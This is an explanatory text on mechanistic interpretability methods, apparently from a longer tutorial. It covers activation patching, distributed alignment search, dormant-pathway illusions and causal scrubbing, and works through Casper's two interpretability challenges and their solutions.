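| neuron copied | from (1,1) into (1,0) | from (1,0) into (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, class 1 | 0, class 0 |
| h1 | 2, class 1 | −1, class 0 |
| h2 | −1, class 0 | 2, class 1 |
| h3 | 1, class 1 | 0, class 0 |

Copying h2 from (1,1) into the run on (1,0) changes the output from 1 to 1 − 2·1 = −1, and the class from 1 to 0. Copying h2 is the only copy that flips the class for this pair, and it works in both directions. For the pair (0,0) and (1,0), copying h1 flips the class in both directions, while copying h2 does nothing because h2 is 0 on both inputs.

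A patch therefore tests only the difference between two inputs. If it changes the output, the neuron has an effect. If it doesn't, that is very weak evidence that the network ignores the neuron, since another pair of inputs might show an effect. With two switches, there are only 16 combinations of base and source, so an investigator can try them all.

### States that no real input produces

After the h2 patch, both h1 and h2 are 1. No setting of the switches produces this pair, because h2 is 1 only when h1 is 2. The patched output, −1, is also lower than the network's output on any real input.

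Such states are common. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that copying single neurons between inputs will eventually produce them for nearly every shape the real activations can form. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes, in which every combination of values is possible. They also found that three other intervention methods produced unnatural states in language models.

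An unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it, as when someone sets h3 to 1,000. It can be misleading if it activates a part of the network that real inputs never activate. Suppose that the XOR network's output also included

3·ReLU(2·h2 − h1).

This term is 0 on all four real inputs, so it would not change the network's answers. But when h1 and h2 are both 1, the term is 3, so the patch would give an output of −1 + 3 = 2 and leave the class at 1. Someone relying on the patch would wrongly conclude that h2 makes no difference between (1,0) and (1,1). Grant and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a hidden pathway produces the answer the investigator expected.

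*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the networks that score language models' answers, measures how unusual a patched activation vector a is by

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where μ is the average activation vector on real inputs and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The library flags a patch if D is above 2. For h1 and h2 in the XOR network, D is 3 in the patched state and at most 1.73 on real inputs, so the check works here. However, the average of D² over the inputs used to fit μ and Σ equals the number of neurons. In a layer of a hundred neurons, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every ordinary activation.

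A flagged result can still be correct. The XOR network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so there is no hidden pathway for the unnatural state to activate, and the patch correctly shows that the output depends on h2.

### Comparing the network with a causal model

Patching can show that a neuron matters without showing what it represents. To test that, the investigator writes down a causal model, a short program whose intermediate variables stand for the concepts the network supposedly computes. For XOR, the program could be:

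- A = at least one switch is on
- B = both switches are on
- answer = A and not B

The investigator then aligns each variable with part of the network, here A with h1 and B with h2. In an interchange intervention, they run the causal model on a base input but set one variable to the value it has on a source input, and make the matching patch in the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the causal model and the network give the same answer. Any disagreement means the causal model is not an exact description of the network under that alignment.

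Copying B from (1,1) into (1,0), for example, makes both A and B true, so the causal model outputs 0. The corresponding patch in the network copies h2 and also gives class 0. There are 16 combinations of base and source for each variable, and the network's output matches the causal model's on all 32 swaps.

A different program for XOR has the variables "only x1 is on" and "only x2 is on" and outputs 1 if either is true. Suppose we align the first with h1 and the second with h2. Copying the second variable's value from (0,1) into (0,0) changes the program's output to 1, but the network still outputs 0 after the matching swap because h2 is 0 on both inputs. This one swap refutes the alignment, though the same program might fit the network under a different alignment.

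A comparison that uses only the class can give a perfect score and still miss an error. Copying h1 from (1,1) into (1,0) raises the output from 1 to 2, even though A is true for both inputs. This happens because h1 is a count, which the label "at least one" describes only roughly.

### Searching for an aligned direction

A correct causal model can fail this test if its variables lie along directions rather than in single neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that detects whether both switches are on. It has no ReLU, and its activations (rounded) are

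- n1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- n2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The class is 1 if n1 + n2 − 1.8 is positive. Suppose the causal model has one variable per switch, the first aligned with n1 and the second with n2. Copying the first variable from (1,1) into (0,1) should change the class to 1. But copying n1 raises the output only from −1.20 to −0.26, so the class stays 0.

The network has rotated the two switches by 20 degrees. If the investigator rotates the activations back, the first coordinate is x1 and the second is x2. Copying the first coordinate and then restoring the 20-degree rotation gives an output of 0.08, and the class changes to 1 as expected.

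Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. It rotates the activations with an adjustable matrix, replaces the coordinates assigned to a variable with those from the source, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the causal model's answer. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed. The investigator still has to choose the causal model, the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

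### The hierarchical-equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, which can be written as (w = x) = (y = z). For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the network had three hidden layers with ReLU neurons. It classified perfectly, even with objects it had not seen in training.

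They compared three causal models. The first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The second has only "the left pair matches" as an intermediate variable, and the third has only the identity of the first object. All three give the right answer to every question, so the network's ordinary outputs can't distinguish them. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in per cent for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 coordinates per variable. Guessing would score about 50.

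| causal model | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both pairs compared | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| left pair compared | 90 | 56 | 50 |
| identity of the first object | 52 | 53 | 51 |

So the first layer already represents whether each pair matches. The scores probably fall after layer 1 because later layers combine the two results. At layer 1, one coordinate per pair was enough for 88 per cent, and two were enough for 97 per cent.

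Without a rotation, the results were much worse. Aligning the variables with the neurons closest to the DAS directions gave 73 per cent at layer 1. A brute-force search did worse, at 60 per cent, because it tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons. An investigator limited to whole neurons would probably have rejected a causal model that fits the network very well.

The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to fit the rotation, so they may be somewhat optimistic. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks to check whether it could fit anything. It did not raise the score in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A layer of 16 neurons is far narrower than that, so the perfect score is unlikely to come from the search's flexibility alone.

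A search inside the "left pair matches" directions for the identity of the first object also scored only 51 per cent, so the network seems to store the relation rather than the two objects. The result was different for a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. DAS found a perfect alignment for "this word implies that word", but those directions split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words.

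### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can produce the expected answer even if the network normally carries the information elsewhere. Their simplest example has three neurons, a, b and c, with activations x, 0 and x. The output is

0·a + 2·b + 1·c = x.

Neuron a varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron b would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only c carries the signal. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the investigator changes the base activations to

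h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)·v.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along an equal mix of a and b raises both neurons by 2. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although c did not change. This happens because the difference in a between the two inputs makes the patch change b, which changes the output.

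The same thing can happen in the XOR network. Across all 16 combinations of base and source, only 10 swaps along an equal mix of h2 and h3 give the output expected if that direction stored x1. All four swaps into (0,1) do, however, so the direction can seem to store x1 if (0,1) is the only base tested. For example, copying from (1,0) into (0,1) raises h2 and h3 by 0.5 each and changes the output from 1 to 0, which is the correct answer for (0,1) with x1 switched on.

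Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 Small, a language model, when it had to supply the last name in a sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and John then hands a bottle of milk to someone. The correct completion is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, first in one layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer built from ordinary neurons. An earlier analysis had found that this MLP contributed very little to the task. They then searched the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the correct name, and how often it had the intended effect of switching the model to the wrong name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

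| what they patched | reduction (%) | answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| same direction without its ignored part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| whole MLP | −8 | 0 |
| direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| same direction without its ignored part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The "ignored part" of a direction is the part that the next relevant weights multiply by zero. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on this part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. This MLP feeds 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its directions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect dormant pathways to be common in MLPs. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, they found an MLP direction with a stronger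 effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about distributed representations. They argue that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-neuron example, they remove the ignored part of c's direction and patch along what is left, which gives an output of 1.8 rather than 5. They get 1.8 because they leave the shortened direction at less than length 1. Rescaling it, as the patching formula requires, gives 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse. The mix of a and b also gives 5 once its ignored part is removed, so the test can't separate the two directions in this example. This doesn't undermine the GPT-2 result, where removing the ignored part affected the two directions very differently.

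Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large relative reduction in logit difference can also reflect a very small change in probability. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often share a task, so one that moves the logit difference halfway can matter even if it doesn't switch the answer alone. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only reproduce the source's answer, and may not work for other facts.

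The two groups disagree about what to call a direction that works only under intervention, but they agree more than that dispute suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they switched about 70 per cent of answers through the residual stream and 4 per cent through the MLP, and concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about name order. Whatever such a direction is called, Makelov and colleagues' checks are worth running for anyone who wants to know how the network handles ordinary inputs.

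### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far usually change one variable at a time. Causal scrubbing makes every activation swap that should be harmless if an explanation is correct, in a single run. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, start with a causal model and a map from its variables to parts of the network, then work backwards from the output. If a neuron supposedly represents a concept, they replace its activation with one from a random input that has the same value for that concept. If a neuron supposedly doesn't matter, the replacement can come from any input.

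They use activations from real inputs rather than zeros or averages because the claim is that a neuron carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it. The measure is the share of the network's performance that survives,

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original),

where L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs. A value well below 100 per cent means that some supposedly harmless swap was not harmless.

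One explanation is that h1 represents "at least one is on", h2 represents "both are on" and h3 doesn't matter. Under this explanation, h1 for the input (1,1) can come from any input with a switch on, so it is 1, 1 or 2, while h2 stays at 1. The output is −1, −1 or 0, so the class is always 0, which is correct. The class is also correct for the other three inputs, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent.

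Squared error gives a lower score. With target outputs of 0 and 1, the original loss is 0, the scrubbed loss is 1/3 and the random loss is 1/2, so only a third of the loss is recovered. Under the alternative explanation that h1 represents the number of switches that are on, every swap leaves the output unchanged and the score is 100 per cent. Whether scrubbing can detect the error in "at least one" depends on the measure.

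Chan and colleagues warn that a wrong explanation can still pass. Vague explanations pass easily because they allow few swaps. An extreme example is to claim only that the whole hidden layer determines the answer. A high score is therefore stronger evidence when the explanation is specific enough to allow many swaps.

### Choosing the cheapest test

An investigator should first work out which observation would contradict the claim, then look for it using as few runs as possible and, ideally, without training anything.

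| claim | cheapest test | result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| this neuron has no effect | patch it between inputs on which it differs | the output changes for any pair |
| these neurons carry the concept | patch them together between inputs that differ in the concept | the answer does not follow the source |
| later layers need this decodable concept | remove its direction | performance does not fall |
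| the network combines A and B in this way | make a swap for which a rival causal model gives a different answer | the network gives the rival's answer |
| this explanation covers everything that matters | causal scrubbing | much of the performance is lost |

Patching a group of neurons is a useful test only if information can bypass them. In the XOR network, copying the entire hidden layer always reproduces the source's output, because the output depends on nothing else. In GPT-2, the residual stream bypasses the MLP, so patching the whole MLP was informative, and it needed no search. The −8 per cent that Makelov and colleagues measured was a good reason to doubt any direction found inside that MLP. It is still possible that two parts of the MLP carry the concept with opposite effects that cancel, which patching the whole MLP would miss.

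## Two classifiers trained on a secret rule

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, set two public challenges in which researchers could not choose test cases that suited their methods. He invented two labelling rules, kept them secret, trained a small network on each and released the networks. To win, someone had to recover a program for the rule and explain how the network worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn together did both for one network, an image classifier. For the other, which classified pairs of numbers, they explained the network but did not recover the rule, and people still disagree about whether that counts as a solution.

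In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complains that researchers had often cherry-picked the models and tasks they explained. One of his examples is the GPT-2 task with Mary, John and the bottle of milk. The accepted explanation was that the model finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one left. This fitted the sentences its discoverers chose to study, but Casper tried one in which Alice reminds Bob of Charlie's birthday and adds that Charlie wants roller skates, and then Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the explanation predicts "Alice", but GPT-2 Small correctly answers "Charlie".

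A secret rule stops investigators from picking a convenient task or steering their explanation towards an answer they already know. But the person who sets the challenge can still choose an easy rule, and knows only the rule. Casper trained both networks in the ordinary way, so he could confirm a guess about the labelling rule but had no independent record of how the networks computed the labels.

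### The image network

Casper's first rule sorted the handwritten digits of MNIST into two classes of roughly equal size, regardless of which digit each image showed. He trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 labelled images, and it classified 95.58 per cent of the test images correctly. Entrants received the network, the images without their labels, and some hints, including that a single sentence could describe the rule and a picture of a handwritten "1" from the dataset.

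Writing as StefanHex (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim published the team's solution on 9 May. They started at the output and worked backwards. The last hidden layer has 200 neurons, and the output layer gives each of them one weight for class 1 and one for class 0. Subtracting one from the other leaves a single weight per neuron,

logit difference = Σ (w1,i − w0,i)·h_i + constant,

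where h_i is the activation of neuron i. These 200 differences define the only direction in the layer that affects the decision.

Next they applied PCA to the 200 activations. Two directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance, and plotting the images along them produced a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 on both arms. The logit-difference direction pointed towards the corner. PCA does not always show a concept this clearly. For Lampinen and colleagues, it hid the harder of the two concepts that their network computed. Casper's network had only one decision to compute, which probably explains why that decision dominated the plot.

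A V with one class at the corner suggests a single underlying quantity, with class 1 at both extremes and class 0 in the middle. The opposite of XOR has the same form, since the two switches match when 0 or 2 of them are on. No single threshold on such a quantity can separate the classes. A network can separate them with two groups of neurons, one that becomes active as the quantity rises and another as it falls, much like the fold that Wei and colleagues constructed.

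To find out what the quantity was, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used feature visualisation, which generates an input that makes a chosen neuron or direction as active as possible. Visualising the logit-difference direction, the PCA directions and the arms of the V produced nothing clear. Visualising all 200 neurons one at a time worked better. Many pictures showed either a "1" or its inverse, a dark "1" on a bright background. The neurons with "1" pictures were the largest contributors to one arm of the V, and those with inverted pictures were the largest contributors to the other. All the neurons with an appreciable effect pushed the output towards class 1. The network apparently defaulted to class 0 when neither group became active.

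The PCA plot then helped explain Casper's hint, a picture of a "1", which lay farther out along its arm than any other image. The farthest image on the other arm was an ordinary "0", which did not help. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn eventually tried the hint picture with black and white swapped. This image was not in the dataset, but it matched the direction of the second arm.

They still needed an exact rule, which they found by trial and error. They judged each candidate in two ways, by how cleanly it separated the network's two classes and by how closely it followed the first PCA direction. The second comparison gave them a continuous measure of progress, so they could tell whether a wrong rule was at least getting closer. Their final rule gives each image the score

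s = Σ p_i·(c_i − 0.5),

where p_i is the brightness of pixel i in the image, from 0 to 255, and c_i is its brightness in the hint picture, from 0 to 1. Bright pixels on the stroke of the "1" raise the score, and bright pixels elsewhere lower it. An image belongs to class 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise. This places about 17,000 images in class 1 for resembling the "1", about 14,000 in class 1 for resembling its inverse, and the remaining 29,000 in class 0.

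The rule agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of the images. The network is wrong on more than 4 per cent of test images, so even the true rule would agree with it only about 96 per cent of the time, and a higher figure would not necessarily have been better.

Casper confirmed that they had found the rule, although he had written it differently. His program measured the L1 distance between each image and the hint picture, which is the sum of the differences in brightness over all pixels. Small and large distances gave class 1 and medium distances gave class 0. The two versions are nearly the same. With all brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, and if every pixel of the hint picture is either fully black or fully white, then for each pixel

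|p − c| = c − 2p·(c − 0.5).

Summing this over the image shows that the distance is a constant minus twice the score, so a medium distance corresponds to a medium score. The two rules differ only because handwritten strokes have some grey pixels at their edges.

Casper regrets having published the picture. One person used it to find the rule by experimenting with the network without looking inside, although Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the picture. Recovering the rule therefore did not by itself show that mechanistic interpretability had been necessary, and the evidence about the mechanism had to come from interventions.

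### Testing the explanation of the image network

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn hypothesized that 48 of the 200 neurons detect similarity to the "1", 31 detect similarity to its inverse, and the other 121 are "dead" and have no effect. They first tried to test this by setting the detectors to zero. This should have removed the evidence for class 1, but setting the inverse detectors to zero moved almost every image into class 1.

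The reason was that these neurons have negative activations, not zero, when an image doesn't resemble the inverted "1", and this lowers the logit difference. Suppose the group contributes −4 for such an image and the rest of the network contributes +2. The total is −2, so the network assigns the image to class 0. Setting the group to zero raises the total to +2, which moves the image to class 1 even though it doesn't resemble the inverted "1". Zero is a natural "off" value for a ReLU neuron whose activation is usually zero, but setting these neurons to zero partially activated them.

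They therefore replaced each activation with the neuron's lowest value in the dataset. The results then matched their predictions. On images closer to the inverted "1", ablating the inverse detectors reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, which is chance, while ablating the "1" detectors barely changed it. On images closer to the "1", the effects were reversed. Accuracy presumably fell to chance because the network then put nearly every image in the affected half of the data into class 0, which is correct about half the time.

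This is good evidence that the two groups do different jobs, because a single ablation had to harm classification of one half of the images and spare the other. It is weaker evidence about the rule itself, because detectors for some other pair of opposed patterns might have produced a similar result if those patterns divided the images in roughly the same way.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested the rule and the grouping together with causal scrubbing, which makes every swap of activations that should be harmless if the explanation is right. They replaced the activations of the 121 dead neurons with values from random images. When a detector should have been inactive, they used its value from any other image that should leave it inactive. When it should have been active, they used its value from an image with a similar score, and they varied how similar the score had to be.

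Between 93 and 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same when the scores had to match within 1 per cent, and fewer did with looser matching. Guessing would have given the same label about half the time, so the explanation accounts for roughly seven eighths of the gap between guessing and the intact network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn conclude that about 6 per cent of the network's behaviour does not fit their hypothesis. This includes the 3.8 per cent of images on which their rule and the network already disagreed.

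The explanation covers the final layers well but treats the convolutional layers as a single step. It identifies what the 200 neurons respond to but not how the earlier layers compute that response. Casper still calls the solution thorough and a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, and he considers the scrubbing result its most compelling evidence.

Other networks trained on the same images have been much harder to explain. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that MNIST classifiers with even one hidden layer were poorly understood, and that their neurons appeared inscrutable. They suggest superposition as one possible cause. Casper's rule compares every image with one template, so his network may have had little reason to pack several concepts into the same neurons, though a classifier of ten digits might do so.

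### The number-pair network

The second challenge used a one-layer transformer that classifies pairs of whole numbers, each from 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, few enough to draw the complete truth table as a picture with one pixel per pair. Casper trained the network on half of the pairs, and it classified 98.6 per cent of all pairs correctly, with about 180 errors. Entrants could see the correct label and the network's label for every pair, but the program that produced the correct labels was secret. In the picture, irregular horizontal bars crossed regions with curved edges, and the network's mistakes lay near the curves.

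The input is three tokens: a number A, a number B, and a marker that is always the same. The network outputs the class at the marker's position. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 128 numbers. Eight attention heads then copy information from the other positions into the marker's position. A head's attention pattern, the proportions in which it draws on each position, normally varies with the input. Finally, an MLP with 1,024 neurons processes the result.

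StefanHex published the solution to this challenge on 25 May 2023 under the same title as the first. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no obvious regularity in the attention patterns, so they fixed every head's pattern at its average over the dataset. The altered network gave the same answer as the original on 92.9 per cent of pairs and the correct answer on 92.7 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so most of the classification did not depend on attention patterns changing from pair to pair.

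Fixing the attention also makes the network much easier to analyse. The vector at the marker's position, after attention and before the MLP, becomes

r = constant + u(A) + v(B),

where u(A) is one vector for each possible first number and v(B) is one for each possible second number. Up to this point, the two numbers do not interact at all.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied PCA to r and were surprised to find that a plot of the first two directions already separated the classes clearly before the MLP. Class 1 filled a corner of the plot bounded by two straight edges, so the separation was not linear. Each edge corresponds to a threshold on one direction. They called the two directions α and β, and an input is in class 1 if it is above both thresholds. Using only these two measurements, they reproduced 97.4 per cent of the original network's answers and 97.9 per cent of the answers with attention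 fixed.

The remaining work for the MLP is an AND. When the inputs are two on-off switches, a weighted sum can compute AND without a hidden layer. The values along α and β are continuous, though, and in a weighted sum a very high α could compensate for a low β. A nonlinear step prevents this. For thresholds a and b, the sum

−ReLU(a − α) − ReLU(b − β)

is 0 when both values are above their thresholds and negative otherwise, however high one of them may be. The real network uses many more neurons and only approximates an AND, but plots after the MLP showed that the corner had become a boundary that a linear readout could use.

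Because r is a sum, the value along α is, apart from a constant, one number that depends on A plus another that depends on B. The same is true of β, where larger values of B tend to raise the value. Listing these contributions for every possible number turns each direction into a filter over the table of pairs. The two filters together consist of four lists of 114 numbers, with one entry per token. Passing every pair through both filters and the AND reproduced 91.5 per cent of the original network's answers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised the shapes in the table in compressed form and had not learned any equations.

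They tested both halves of this account. If the filters determine the positions in the PCA plot, pairs with the same value on one filter should lie along a line parallel to that filter's threshold, and they did. To test the AND, they added random vectors to r and checked whether an input changed class when it crossed one of the edges. It did for small vectors, but the prediction soon failed as the vectors got larger. They thought this was reasonable because large vectors create activations that the network never has on real inputs, and the MLP only approximates an AND.

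Causal scrubbing then tested the step from r to the answer in several stages. The table shows the percentage of labels preserved in the original network and in the version with fixed attention.

| swaps made | original | fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| everything except the first three PCA directions | 99.3 | 92.6 |
| everything except the first two | 97.1 | 91.2 |
| also α and β, on the same side of the threshold | 94.1 | 89.1 |
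| also one filter across its threshold, if the other is below its own | 94.1 | 88.8 |

The last row tests the AND directly. If one filter is below its threshold, the answer should be class 0 whatever the other filter does, so swapping the other filter should not change the answer. In the original network, these extra swaps caused no further loss. The losses came earlier, from dropping the third direction and from treating the filters as simply on or off, so the AND is the best-supported part of the explanation.

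The size of the total loss is less clear because it depends on what the figures for the original network measure. They probably measure agreement with the unaltered network, as the post's own summary states, which would make the loss about 6 points. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also describe them as accuracy on the true labels, with a maximum of 98.6 per cent, and put the loss at around 4 points, but one entry is 99.3, which is above that maximum.

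They estimate that each challenge took the two of them about 24 working hours, plus a couple of days for the later tests and the write-up. For the transformer, they tried studying attention patterns, patching attention results and ablating MLP neurons before finding the structure in the embeddings.

### What counts as solved

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover the second rule, and argued that nobody could feasibly read it from the weights because the network had never learned it. Casper then revealed the program. It computes a running total as follows:

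1. Take the whole-number part of A^1.5, find its remainder after division by 8, and subtract 5.
2. Add 3 if A² < 200·√B.
3. Subtract 2 if B² < 600·√A.
4. Add 5.5 if the total is now below −3 and A + B < 133.
5. The class is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise.

When A = 38, A^1.5 is about 234.2, so the remainder is 2 and the total starts at −3. If B is 52 or less, step 3 lowers the total to −5 and step 4 raises it to 0.5, so the class is 1. If B is from 53 to 60, steps 2 and 3 both apply, so the total is −2 and the class is 0. If B is 61 or more, only step 2 applies, so the total is 0 and the class is 1 again.

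It would be surprising if the network had learned to compute A^1.5. Step 1 depends only on A, which has just 113 possible values, and each value appeared in about 56 training pairs. The network could therefore store whatever it needed in that number's embedding. Computing A^1.5 would not have helped, because the network never had to classify a number it had not seen. Some details of the program also cannot be determined from the labels. The total before step 4 is always a whole number, so replacing 5.5 with any value from 5 up to just under 6 leaves all 12,769 labels unchanged.

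Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not regard the missing rule as a loss for mechanistic interpretability, because they aimed to understand what the network does and had worked out most of that. They also did not expect the original rule to improve their predictions of the network's behaviour. The figures only partly support this. The secret rule predicts the network's answer on 98.6 per cent of pairs, which is the network's accuracy, while the two filters predict it on 91.5 per cent. But the rule mispredicts every pair the network gets wrong, and it can't predict the effect of altering an activation.

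Casper agreed that the missing rule was no loss for mechanistic interpretability in general, and declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He could have insisted on a program for the rule, since he had wanted to show how hard it was to find one. He accepted the solution without it because he found the solution illuminating and doubted that anyone could do much better. He and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, donated $1,500 to charity for the two solutions.

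He nevertheless took the result as evidence against the common hope that trained networks contain tidy algorithms, like the one Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer that performed modular addition. Casper argues that networks more often label a point by interpolating from nearby training examples. If so, someone could understand a network in detail and still learn little about the subject it was trained on. He also expects slow progress in explaining larger networks on tasks not chosen for convenience.

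The second challenge is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because Casper deliberately made the rule awkward and gave the network a small, fixed set of numbers, which is easy to memorise. A network that had to handle numbers outside its training set could not rely on a memorised table. But the size of the set can't be the whole explanation, because the modular addition network also used a small, fixed set of numbers. Modular addition has a regular structure, whereas Casper's remainders follow no pattern that would have greatly simplified the network's task.

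Later contests have tended to fix the standard of success in advance. In Acelas's *capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges*, a set of transformer puzzles, a program scores some of the submitted labelling functions on how well they reproduce held-out data. For the number pairs, such a score would need further conditions, because a copy of the network's own outputs would get 98.6 per cent without explaining anything. In Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*, solvers are instead told the task and have to find the algorithm that the network learned. Casper's next competition concerned trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. Because someone plants each trojan on purpose, the judges know both the right answer and the input that reveals it. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries for the competition, which closed in March 2024.

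### A different account of the same transformer

Casper's one criticism of the transformer solution was that it did not explain why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries and handled the horizontal bars so well. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a later 2023 analysis of the same network by another researcher, came closer to an answer. It argues that the network does have a coherent algorithm, which works row by row. A row contains all the pairs with the same first number A.

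From low B to high B, the class in each row follows one of six patterns: all 1, all 0, one change in either direction, or two changes starting from either class. For example, the row for A = 38 goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. Each row's pattern and the points where it changes are enough to reproduce the whole table. The network's errors fit this description, with none in rows with a single class, some in rows with one change, and generally more in rows with two. The bars depend only on A, so the network can get them right by identifying the row, but near a curved boundary it also needs a precise value of B.

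The proposed mechanism combines four main kinds of MLP neuron. One kind pushes the right-hand part of a row towards class 1, and another pushes the whole row towards class 1. Of the other two, one pushes the left part towards class 0 and the other pushes the right part towards class 0. For a row that is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, the network could push the whole row towards class 1 and push both ends more strongly towards class 0. Adding up the contributions of four of the 1,024 neurons, one of each kind, gave the same answer as the network on 98.7 per cent of pairs.

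That is slightly better than the 97.4 per cent from α and β, but the researcher had picked the four neurons deliberately, and they did poorly on many of the rows with two changes. Larger families of neurons with similar behaviour make the account more convincing. An obvious next test is to ablate one family at a time. For example, removing the neurons that push the left part of a row towards class 0 should mainly harm the classification of rows that begin with 0.

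The new analysis also disagreed about attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected its variation to be little more than noise. The researcher fixed some heads at their average patterns and left others working normally, with these results:

| heads working normally | same answer as the network (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 92.9 |
| head 4 | 95.4 |
| head 2 | 97.1 |
| heads 2 and 4 | 98.9 |
| all eight | 100 |

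Leaving any one of the other six heads working raised agreement to at most 93.3 per cent. Two heads therefore account for about 85 per cent of the loss from fixing all the attention. Random noise would probably be spread more evenly across the heads.

Head 2 is also the only head whose positional preference favours B over A. Probes on the marker's vector after attention identified A with 100 per cent accuracy and B with 78 per cent. The researcher hypothesises that attention delivers A intact but B only in blurred form, with B coming mostly through head 2. This would explain errors near the points where a row changes class. The probes show only what can be decoded from the vector, so the ablations are better evidence that these heads matter. Neither test establishes that head 2 carries B in particular.

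As a further check, the researcher set the weights of a similar transformer by hand, using nearly the same mechanism, and it reproduced Casper's rule perfectly. This proves that such a mechanism can work but not that the trained network uses it, and experiments on the hand-built version left the researcher slightly less confident that it does.

The two accounts overlap more than Casper's comments suggest. Casper found the new one compelling and remarked on how different they were. With attention and A fixed, each filter compares a number that depends on B with a threshold. If that number rises or falls steadily with B, the filter divides the row at one point. The AND of two such filters can produce five of the six row patterns. It can't produce the pattern 1, 0, 1 in the row for A = 38, because the part of a row that passes both filters is always a single unbroken stretch. The real filters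 are jagged, so they may still produce this pattern, but rows like this would be useful for comparing the two accounts.

The researcher also questioned whether interpolation and a coherent algorithm are alternatives. The network might apply row rules while estimating the points of change from nearby training examples. The researcher added that if the earlier explanation was wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to detect it. But the scrubbing covered only the step from the marker's vector to the answer, and even there it changed the labels of roughly 600 to 750 pairs, depending on how the scores are interpreted. The network makes only about 180 mistakes in the whole table, so an explanation could pass this test and still be wrong about all of those mistakes.

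## Transformers that classify sequences

Casper's number-pair transformer had only three positions, and most of its answers stayed the same when Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fixed its attention patterns. In longer sequences, a classifier often has to detect a relation between distant tokens, such as an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket. Its output then depends more on attention, so an explanation has to include attention.

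### Layers and positions

A transformer has a separate activation vector for every position in the sequence. Its MLPs process each vector on its own, so only attention heads can move information between positions. From the vector at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it multiplies the query at i by the key at every position j to get a score, turns the scores into proportions a_ij with softmax, and adds the weighted average

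Σ_j a_ij·value_j

to the vector at position i, after one more set of weights. The queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, and the values determine what it copies.

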